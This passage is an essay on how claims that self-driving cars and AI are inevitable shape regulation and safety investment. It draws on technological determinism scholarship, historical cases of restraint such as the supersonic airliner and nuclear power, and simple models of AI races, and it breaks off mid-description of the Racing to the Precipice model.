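# How claims that a technology is inevitable affect safety spending and regulation: self-driving cars and AI

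## What it means to call a technology inevitable

An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology will arrive whatever a given person, company or government does. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits recalls in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024) that people took this view of the printing press and the automobile. Over roughly the past decade, people have said the same of self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI). Such claims can affect safety by changing what people think is worth doing. A regulator who thinks driverless cars will fill the roads regardless has less reason to hold them back, and perhaps more reason to prepare for them. A company that expects a competitor to release the same AI system next month may see little point in another month of tests. People were arguing about whether inevitability claims have these effects long before they began gathering evidence.

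In May 2014 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of Uber, told a technology conference in California that rides would become cheaper once there was no driver to pay. Asked what he would tell Uber's drivers, he replied that this was the way of the world and that people had to find ways to change with it. Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that progress in the technology underlying AI is "inexorable", driven by forces too powerful to stop. He added that people can still change the order in which companies build things, the applications they choose and how they roll them out.

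A speaker who calls a technology inevitable may be making claims about whether, when and in what form it will arrive. Kalanick treated it as certain that self-driving cars would arrive and that the driver's seat would be empty, but he gave no date. Amodei treated arrival as certain but expressly left the form open. John Zimmer, a co-founder of Uber's competitor Lyft, was more specific about timing. He wrote in September 2016 that self-driving fleets would carry most Lyft passengers within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Both dates have passed, and neither prediction has come true.

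These differences matter for policy because a government can still insist on better brakes, a slower rollout or independent tests if only the technology's arrival is certain, but no safety rule can change the technology if its form is certain too. A claim that a technology will arrive, with no date attached, is very hard to refute because believers can respond to every missed deadline by setting a later one.

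### Technological determinism

Claims that a technology is inevitable draw on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner described the naive version of this view, in which technology develops "as the sole result of an internal dynamic" and then molds society to fit its patterns, with no other influence in between. This version combines two claims, one about where technology comes from and one about what it does to people. One can hold either without the other, and a claim of inevitability strictly needs only the first.

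Much of the scholarly argument has concerned technology's effects on society. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, the historians who edited *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), placed determinist views on a scale from hard to soft. Hard determinists credit technology itself with the power to bring about change, while soft determinists treat it as one cause among social, economic, political and cultural ones. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes a tighter wording from David Gunkel, for whom the hard version makes technology "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change" and the soft version makes it a key factor that may help bring change about. This definition of the hard version combines two different claims. If a technology is sufficient for some change, the change will follow once the technology arrives. If it is only necessary,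 the change cannot happen without it but may not happen with it either, so rules and budgets can still do much to affect the outcome.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in an essay in the same volume, sorted the literature differently and found three readings:

- The nomological reading, from the Greek word for law, holds that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future.
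- On the normative reading, technology runs free because people have stopped judging it by anything except efficiency and productivity. They could start again.
- The unintended-consequences reading rests on the observation that even careful people cannot foresee what their inventions will do.

Bimber thought only the nomological reading should be called determinism. That seems right, since the other readings describe human choice and human ignorance. How far any technology is unstoppable in the nomological sense is a historical question. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that anyone outside the popular media believes in nomological determinism.

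The normative reading is the most relevant to regulation because it describes a belief that can help make itself true, which economists and sociologists would call a self-fulfilling expectation. According to Dotson, when officials and citizens come to think that government's proper job is to adapt people to technology, they don't steer the technology, and its course then looks all the more natural. Dotson's example, taken from the historian Shane Hamilton, is the word "agribusiness", which made centralized industrial farming look like the next stage of development in the mid-twentieth-century United States. Dotson counts the word as one factor in farm policy's turn toward corporate subsidies. This historian's reading of documents is plausible, but powerful people promoted the word and some of them presumably wanted the policy as well, so the case cannot show how much effect the word had by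 itself.

Historians and sociologists have spent decades refuting technological determinism, but the belief persists. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt distinguishes several kinds, including a normative one, in which technology has become detached from political accountability, and a justificatory one, which people use to get their plans adopted. In a passage that Dotson quotes, she concludes that scholars cannot dismiss the idea as crude, because it belongs to a public discourse that "seeks to render technology opaque and beyond political intervention and control". Dotson adds, citing Wyatt among others, that everyday experience tends to confirm the belief. Few people, for example, had any part in deciding how their phone would work before it went on sale.

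The belief may also be comforting. Leo Marx, in a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011), wrote that it relieves citizens of difficult decisions but makes them feel more politically powerless. These arguments come from scholars who dislike determinism, and none of them measured how many people believe in it or how the belief affects them. The arguments do show that the belief's truth and its effects are separate questions. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make this point most directly. In a line quoted at the top of G. Pascal Zachary's article in Technology and Society, *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), they write that even if other forces drive history, a belief in technology's power "has real consequences" when influential people hold it.

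Winner rejected both naive determinism and the view that social forces alone shape machines. He distinguished between a community's decision whether to have a technology at all and its later decisions about the technology's features. His example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California perfected from the late 1940s on. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The later addition of electronic sorters again changed the machine's effect on wealth and power in California farming.

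People who lose the argument over whether to adopt a technology can still make many decisions about its design, though not for long. Winner argues that the choice is widest the first time anyone introduces a system. Early decisions then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". If he is right, an official who concludes that there is no hurry because a technology is coming anyway loses the period in which its design is easiest to change.

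Winner also allowed that some technologies require a particular form of social organization. An atomic bomb, for example, has to be controlled through a rigid chain of command, whoever owns it. When Amodei compares AI to a bus that nobody can stop but somebody can steer, he assumes that AI is more like the harvester than the bomb.

### Forecasts, hype and the rival argument

A forecast with a probability differs from a claim of inevitability. Zachary quotes Amodei's September 2025 remark that there is "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" with AI. Amodei thus treats the progress of AI as certain and its outcome as uncertain, which is consistent. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the researcher danah boyd (2024) reduces deterministic thinking to the form "if x, then y". She recommends thinking like a good doctor, who knows that a treatment makes some futures more likely and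 others less likely, and who watches the patient and adjusts.

To call a technology inevitable is to claim that it will arrive whatever anyone does, not just that it is very likely to arrive. A forecaster may be 95 percent sure that every new car will have a certain safety device in ten years because a law requires it. That forecast depends entirely on the government keeping the law, so it is not a claim that the device is inevitable.

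Hype is exaggeration about how good or how powerful a technology is. It often accompanies claims of inevitability, but a company seeking a subsidy may exaggerate its product's merits while warning that the product will fail without the money. People with nothing to sell also make inevitability claims. Boyd observes that critics of technology make deterministic claims as readily as its promoters do, since "social media will destroy democracy" has the same structure as the sales pitch. Zachary's example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who began a 2025 video on AI and jobs by saying that everybody agrees AI will transform the country and the world. Sanders treated AI's arrival as settled but not who would benefit from it, and he went on to ask for measures including a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.

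The rival argument holds that restraint is pointless because a competitor or another country will build the technology anyway. Eisikovits, who rejects most talk of AI inevitability as misleading, grants that this argument "has real purchase" in national security. If China and Russia are developing autonomous weapons, the United States has a reason not to fall behind. But he objects that the argument crowds out arms control. He can raise this objection because the argument, unlike one based on a technology's internal dynamic, is about particular parties who can be negotiated with. It is possible to find out what they are doing and sometimes to make a deal with them.

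### Regulatory posture, safety investment and two kinds of car

An inevitability claim could affect safety by changing what governments require and what companies spend. Regulatory posture means the approach a regulator favors: proof of safety before use, voluntary guidance, reporting and recall after use, or no rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives an example of the after-use posture: Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and only then began to clean them up. Adam Thierer, of the free-market Mercatus Center, has defended a similar posture as a general principle, under the name "permissionless innovation". As Dotson quotes him, governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and deal with problems later. Regulators of new medicines,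 by contrast, require trials before use.

Rules also differ in purpose. Some rules restrain a technology by delaying or blocking it, as a ban on driverless trucks would. Others protect people by making the technology less harmful once it is in use, as crash reporting or a braking standard might. An inevitability claim, if true, is an argument against restraint but, if anything, an argument for protection, because protective rules are useful only if the technology is used. People do not always distinguish between the two, and a speaker who opposes both has a reason to blur them.

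Safety investment means money, staff, computing power or time spent on reducing harm rather than on capability or speed to market. The standard examples are nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers build redundant layers of protection into equipment, procedures and training so that one failure does not become a catastrophe. The UCLA article lists this among the reasons both have better safety records than people expected in the 1970s. A second cooling system is expensive and produces no electricity, which is why people who want to move faster may press for cuts to safety investment.

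A self-driving car drives itself in some conditions, as do the driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, has run in Phoenix since 2020. Driver assistance may steer, brake and keep the car in its lane for hours, but a person must supervise it the whole time and remains the driver. Tesla's Autopilot was driver assistance when it was introduced in 2015. The two raise different safety problems, because people supervising driver assistance stop paying attention, while a driverless car has no driver to step in. A regulator's decision about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. Even so, forecasts that self-driving cars would arrive soon influenced how buyers and officials saw driver assistance.

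### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a timing problem in regulating new technology. Early on, society can still change a technology, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The UCLA article explains that businesses, workers and customers have by then gathered around the technology and will fight to keep it as it is.

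People can use a claim of inevitability to argue against acting at both stages of the dilemma. Early on, they can say that the technology is coming anyway and that rules would be premature, and later that it is already here. Anyone who accepts the claim at both stages will never find the right time to act.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. The UCLA article points to decades of success in managing pollution and industrial hazards, and finds that control works best where people understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. It also works where precautions are built into equipment and routines. Control has been less successful for newly identified mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". By that standard, self-driving cars should be easier to control than general-purpose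 AI, which has almost all the features of the hard cases. Crashes are a familiar harm, although the software errors that lead to them are new.

Collingridge's remedies, as listed by Genus and Stirling, include keeping options open, making technology less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, since small units are easier to alter or abandon. All of these remedies depend on people seeing more than one path for a technology, and those who call its form inevitable deny that there is more than one.

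### From claim to harm: what the evidence must show

The argument that inevitability claims affect people's safety has four linked steps: someone makes the claim, someone with power over safety believes it, that person makes a different decision as a result, and the decision leads to more or less harm.

Most of the writing on technological determinism documents the claim that a technology is inevitable, but only infers that decision-makers believed it, that it influenced their decisions, and that harm followed. For example, a transcript can prove that a witness told a state legislative committee that driverless cars were coming regardless. A legislator who then voted for a permissive law may not have believed the claim, even after repeating it, since politicians repeat convenient things. A legislator who did believe it may still have voted for the law because of jobs in the district. Even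 if the claim decided the vote, the law may have harmed nobody, because the companies may have tested carefully for their own reasons.

It is also unclear whether calling a technology inevitable increases or reduces safety spending and regulation. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a paper on opposition to AI, notes that people use inevitability to argue both for adopting AI and for adapting to it and preparing for it. Preparation may well include safety work. A legislator who thinks self-driving cars are certain to come could fund a crash-investigation unit for that reason.

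When claims of inevitability and weak safety decisions appear together, the claims may not have caused the decisions. Commercial interest could explain both. Eisikovits says companies that sell AI want people to think it necessary, and boyd says venture capitalists like deterministic pitches. Companies also pay lobbyists, who could win lenient rules even if the claim persuaded no one. In other cases, the decision may come before the claim. Leonardi and Jackson (2004) studied the public stories that leaders of high-tech organizations told at times of change, and found them invoking technological inevitability to justify managerial decisions rather than taking responsibility for them. Better evidence that the claim itself influences decisions would come from cases where officials heard it from people with nothing to gain, or from experiments in which only some participants hear it.

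Real competition is another explanation. A company whose competitor is about to launch may cut its testing short even if nobody has called the technology inevitable. To separate the effect of belief from that of competition, it helps to look at cases where people believed in a race but there was little actual competition. Zachary describes one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs were becoming possible and hinting at German interest in uranium. The United States went on to spend an enormous amount building the bomb before Germany could, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The episode concerns building a weapon, not safety spending, so it shows only that belief in a race can influence decisions independently of actual competition.

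Finally, the claim that a technology is inevitable may be good information. If the technology is coming, an official who stops trying to block it and starts writing rules for its use has acted sensibly on a true claim, and a study would be wrong to count this as damage done by rhetoric. Failed forecasts can help show whether people were responding to information or to rhetoric. When the fleets of driverless cars that Zimmer expected by 2021 did not appear, people acting on information should have revised their plans, while those who had only accepted that the cars were coming had no reason to do so.

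## How far technologies are in fact unstoppable

How hard a technology is to stop determines whether calling it inevitable informs officials or misleads them. The general argument for inevitability combines an observation about inventors with a theory of competition, and concludes that nobody can resist a technology for long.

### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly in *Convergence* (2010). Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had thought of running a railroad on electricity. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked,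 "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once two conditions are met: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A government can do little about knowledge already in print, but it has more influence over what investigators work on, since they tend to go where the grants, jobs and permissions are.

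Suppose thirty teams work separately on an invention and each has a 10 percent chance of making it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 95 percent, so an engineer on that team can truthfully say that quitting would change almost nothing. A rule or funding cut that halves both the number of teams and each team's chances lowers it to 54 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Over many years, the chance that some team succeeds still approaches certainty unless the rule reduces the yearly chance to almost nothing, so shared restraint usually only delays the invention.

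The cases that Ogburn and Thomas collected are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but they don't show whether a whole society can choose not to develop a technology, because the list contains only inventions that somebody made. Ogburn and Thomas also thought that such inventions could not be known in advance, so citing them in support of a forecast conflicts with their own view.

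### Competition

Inventing a technology does not guarantee that people will use it. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, an essay against inevitability claims, that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, has argued that military and economic competition can close this gap. A state or company that adopts a more productive technology gains an advantage over those without it. The others copy it or lose wars, markets and eventually their independence, so most of the survivors have adopted it. This can happen even if nobody wants it, and people who dislike the outcome cannot escape it by abstaining. In Dafoe's version of determinism, a society has less room to choose when competition is stronger.

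Even strong competition may take effect slowly. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe studied how armed forces adopted electricity, a process that took decades. They describe the military effects of general-purpose technologies such as electricity as "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". If they are right, a country that adopts such a technology a few years late may lose very little.

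The argument from competition also assumes that whoever builds first comes out ahead. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, varied that assumption in a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then added a chance that building, by anyone, destroys everything, which costs each side ten units. If p is that chance, one side's expected payoffs are:

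| This side's choice | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

When p is below 45 percent, each side does better by building whatever the other does, which is the situation the rival argument describes. Above 90 percent, neither side ever gains by building. In between, each side does best by copying the other, so both may race or both may hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Grace acknowledges that the payoffs are invented, and real competitors would disagree about p. A competitor that thinks the danger is small will build regardless, which can break an agreement among those who think it is large. Still, the game shows that a valuable prize and a determined competitor are not enough to make a race unavoidable, because the competitors must also think they would survive winning.

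### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, combined these arguments and applied them to AI in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. They cite the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876. They also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had street grids, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies despite having had no contact for over 10,000 years.

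They claim that both AI's arrival and the form it takes are inevitable. They argue that AI that replaces a worker entirely will outcompete AI that only helps one, because a person using a tool can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand. They conclude that companies will build AI that replaces workers, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

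In their AI example, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But the computing power existed because people had paid for it, and someone had to want to use it for language models. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Other inventions have gone much longer without a sponsor. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, and Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to make a drug from it until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

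Barnett and colleagues respond to two common counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas could do the same job for nearly the same price. They also say human cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. Their final claim, which is narrower than the image of the stream suggests, is that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They concede that delay and regulation may be possible even then.

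Drago objects that nobody could refute this claim, since any technology that people gave up could be said not to have been decisive. That is right if one judges a technology's advantage only after seeing what people did. But one can test the claim by asking beforehand whether the technology has substitutes, how soon it brings benefits, and how much a rival would gain from it. Drago also finds it suspicious that Mechanize, a company so sure of the future, advertises for engineers at the end of the essay. This is a fair point about motive, though a person can consistently believe that something is certain to happen and want it to happen sooner.

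### Technologies that people stopped or slowed

Grace's main argument against inevitability is that people often restrain technologies. Grace says concern about safety or ethics has greatly slowed many valuable ones, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace labels several of the examples as guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The dates and causes of three better-documented cases show more precisely what people managed to prevent.

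In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, within days of Pan American taking options on the Anglo-French Concorde. Supporters warned for the next eight years that Europe and the Soviet Union would otherwise take the market. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and the possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end funding, and Boeing, which had never expected to finance the airplane alone, gave it up. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

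The rivals did go ahead. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months, and Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines ever bought it. Those who warned that rivals would build the airplane were right about that but wrong about what the rivals would gain. The case is a poor guide to stopping a technology that is cheap to copy, because a supersonic airliner needed government money and Congress could stop the American one by refusing to provide it. The case is more useful for judging claims about what rivals stand to gain. Legislators who hear that a competitor is about to win a market should ask for evidence that the market exists. The restraint was also reversible, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land.

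**Nuclear power.** American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but they cancelled every one they ordered after 1974, and from 1979 they placed no new orders for almost thirty years. Orders collapsed in 1975, as construction costs and interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. That was four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often blame for the decline. The accident and the rules that followed made reactors an even worse investment. France, which had little coal or oil, decided in 1974 to build reactors as fast as it could, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. Germany also built reactors, and it closed its last three in April 2023.

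Countries with access to much the same physics made opposite choices about nuclear power, and none of them fell to a competitor as a result. Barnett and colleagues are right that substitutes made this possible. A government that does without reactors can buy gas, but it is less clear what it could buy in place of advanced AI. Reactors are also large, slow to build and impossible to hide. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that economic value alone does not force adoption, but weak evidence about a technology whose users can outcompete non-users.

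**Heritable human genome editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials of heritable editing. Grace finds this restraint notable because countries arrived at it without an explicit agreement, even though genetically improving their populations might have made them more competitive.

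Human embryo editing is relatively easy to copy, since the CRISPR method is public and a well-equipped fertility laboratory could use it. Yet the restraint has held against widespread use for years, so ease of copying alone does not make a technology unstoppable. The comparison with AI is limited because an edited child gives a country no advantage for decades, and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead. The rules also failed to stop the first case, which produced three children. A breach with AI could spread much further, because a single person who posts a dangerous model online can supply everyone who wants a copy. The future of embryo editing is also unsettled. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether it could be done safely.

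### Technologies that are cheap to copy and valuable to rivals

Encryption software is a closer match for AI, and attempts to restrain it largely failed. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, restricted its export and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials read private messages. Barnett and colleagues say this effort collapsed within five years because the software spread over the internet anyway. They say the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case it investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years and never charged him. Court rulings and policy changes then removed most of the controls.

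Although the controls could not stop encryption, they changed its design for a time and made it less safe. American companies shipped deliberately weakened versions to foreign customers, and some servers still supported the weak codes long after the law had changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force modern browsers to use those codes.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are immensely valuable to rivals but hard to copy. Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but more than half a century later nine do. Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control technology and conclude that it failed, which is true if control means that nobody builds them. The number of nuclear-armed countries has stayed low partly for a physical reason. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are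 skeptical of drastic AI controls, explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nonproliferation could work because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain. Nonproliferation also took decades of diplomacy and inspection, and sometimes military force.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable bottleneck. They write that the main techniques are public and that other countries can match the leading models within months. They may understate the importance of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make and developers need in enormous numbers to train a leading model. A chip shortage can slow a competitor trying to train such a model, but it does much less to stop people from running one that has already been released, so the comparison with encryption holds for released models.

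Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known opponents of technological determinism in AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects the idea that AI determines its own future and compares it with electricity and the internet. Yet in the later essay they urge governments to prepare for the day when dangerous capabilities "inevitably become widely available". The two positions are consistent because Narayanan and Kapoor think the invention of AI methods is nearly impossible to contain, while product development and the slow adoption of AI by people and organizations are open to influence.

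Their historical model is electrification. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise factories' productivity, because owners first had to rebuild their plants and reorganize the work. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because engineers could improve them only by driving in real conditions, and safety concerns limited how quickly they could expand each round of trials. A later guide on the authors' website, AI as Normal Technology, concludes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions can step in at many points.

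AI methods have improved since early 2025 much faster than the examples in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay suggest. The essay also leaves out military AI. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), replies that AI may be very different from a "normal" technology, and that this makes better governance and safety research urgent. Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that require adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to reorganize its work.

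Driverless taxis are easier to control than AI models because each is a physical vehicle with an owner and a license, and it drives on public roads where the authorities can stop it. They also involve a familiar kind of harm. A city that makes its operators wait loses nothing when a competitor runs taxis in another country.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Some forecasts about technology come true because people act on them. Sociologists of technology have studied this since the 1990s, mainly through historical and documentary cases. Harro van Lente described the process in *Promising Technology* (1993). To win money and staff, engineers make a promise about what a new technology could do. Once sponsors accept the promise, it becomes a requirement, with milestones and people whose job is to meet them. Suppliers and competitors see the activity and make their own plans. By then, withdrawing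 means writing off equipment, breaking contracts and putting careers at risk, so people have reason to continue even if they have begun to doubt the promise.

In their 2006 review of this research, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, treated expectations as helping to produce the future as well as describing it. They also discussed how the people closest to the research are often less certain of its promise than those who hear about it secondhand, a pattern that matters for legislators.

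Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. Nothing in physics required either pace. Making a new generation of chips takes lenses, chemicals, design software and factories from many different companies, and each loses money if it is ready much earlier or later than the rest, so they used the forecast as a common schedule. From the 1990s the American chip industry, and later an international group, published detailed roadmaps that set out what every part of the process had to achieve and by when. A company that doubted the schedule still had to keep to it, because its competitors were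 planning to.

The industry kept up the pace for decades, but doing so took increasing research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the doubling required more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Even so, Intel's next generation of chips slipped by several years in the second half of the 2010s, and the international group published its last traditional roadmap in 2016. The shared forecast seems to have influenced timing a great deal, within the limits of physics and cost. The size of that influence can only be inferred, since nobody can observe a chip industry without the forecast, and chips that kept getting cheaper would have attracted investment anyway.

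Whether a government can stop a technology depends heavily on the terms it has agreed to, as supersonic airliners show. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in a 1962 treaty that had no provision for either to leave. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages, and it stayed in. The American program rested on much the same forecast of demand, but Congress funded it year by year and could end it with a vote. By the mid-1960s a British minister could accurately have said that Concorde was inevitable, but only because an earlier government had signed the treaty.

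### Arrival, timing and form

Preventing a technology from arriving at all has been harder than limiting its spread. The supersonic airliner flew, a scientist edited human embryos that were carried to birth, and encryption spread, each against the efforts of at least one powerful government. People did stop some of these technologies from spreading, which is what matters for most purposes, but those technologies were expensive, had substitutes or were slow to bring benefits. AI models have few of these features. Historians may also underestimate how often restraint works, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. However, some abandoned technologies would have failed even without opposition, as Concorde's poor sales suggest.

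People have sped up or delayed technologies by years, and often by decades. A ban delayed vaccine trials for a generation, lack of interest held up penicillin for eleven years, and a shared forecast kept chipmakers to a schedule. Competition limits how much people can change the timing, but they can still change it. For AI models, a lead or a delay may amount to months, which is still enough time for a round of tests.

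Form has been the most open of the three, if it includes how widely people use a technology and on what terms. France and Germany had the same reactor technology but made opposite choices about using it, and even the encryption controls, which failed at their main purpose, changed what companies sold. But the freedom to shape a technology is greatest early on, as Winner argued. Most of the world's power reactors descend from a design that the US Navy chose for submarines around 1950, before a civilian industry existed. Officials may be reasonable to stop trying to prevent a technology's arrival, but they would need much better evidence to conclude that its design and the conditions of its use are also beyond their control.

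## How expected arrival changes the value of delay and of safety work

Simple arithmetic shows how far the belief that a technology is coming anyway weakens the case for delaying it, and what the belief does to the case for making it safer. Let H be the expected harm if the official does nothing, q the chance that the technology arrives anyway if the official holds it back, and r the share of the harm that protection removes. Restraint prevents harm only if the technology then fails to arrive, so it saves (1 − q)H. Protection saves rH. With H at 100 and r at 0.3, the savings before costs are:

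| Chance of arrival despite restraint (q) | Restraint saves | Protection saves | Both together save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 37 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Restraint saves more than protection when q is below 0.7 and less when q is above it. Protection on its own saves the same amount at every value of q. For an official who is already holding the technology back, protection becomes more valuable as q rises, because the technology is more likely to get through anyway. Adding protection saves another 15 when q is 0.5 and another 27 when q is 0.9.

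Suppose that restraint costs 20, mostly in benefits that people go without, and protection costs 10. When q is 0.5, both are worth doing. When q is 0.9, restraint has a net loss of 10 while protection still has a net gain of 20, so a sensible official would drop the ban and keep the braking standard. The official would drop both only if they also thought that nobody could change the technology's form. If they believe r is 0.05, they expect protection to save 5 and cost 10, so doing nothing looks best.

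Believing that a technology will arrive can also increase spending on safety. Suppose an official thinks driverless trucks have a 40 percent chance of ever working and expects 100 units of harm if they do. The expected harm, H, is then 40, and protection that removes 30 percent of it saves 12. Once the official is sure the trucks will work, H is 100 and the same protection saves 30. If the protection costs 20 and has to be in place before the trucks arrive, as trained crash investigators do, it is worth buying only after the official accepts that the trucks are coming.

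### Delay when arrival is certain

The formula gives restraint no value when q is 1 because it leaves out what people can do with extra time. If engineers can raise r from 0.3 to 0.5 in a year, a year's delay saves 20 even though the technology is certain to arrive. The delay has to apply to everyone, however, because it gains very little if another company releases the same product on the original date.

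*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models the effects of delay as AI companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress means companies know more about safety when they reach each stage, but also spend more months running dangerous systems. If all the danger came from using these systems, and none from building stronger ones, delay could do more harm than good. In Gan's main scenario, the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. Three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while a shared limit on research extends the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to about 4 percent.

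Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses. It does show how valuable delay can be to someone who accepts that the technology is coming. In the same scenario, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, still leaves a 54 percent chance of catastrophe if the race doesn't slow. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

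The value of q may depend on what the decision-maker does. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government that estimates q from its rivals' behavior while racing them will therefore tend to overestimate it.

### Racing to the Precipice

In the arithmetic so far, protection costs money but doesn't affect who builds the technology. If a company that stops to run tests has a 60 percent chance of losing its place to a competitor whose product has no protection, its tests save 12 on average rather than 30. A regulator whose standard applies to every car sold in the country doesn't have this problem at home, though it may worry about companies abroad.

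*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the case in which safety always weakens a team's position in the race to build the first powerful AI. Each of several teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

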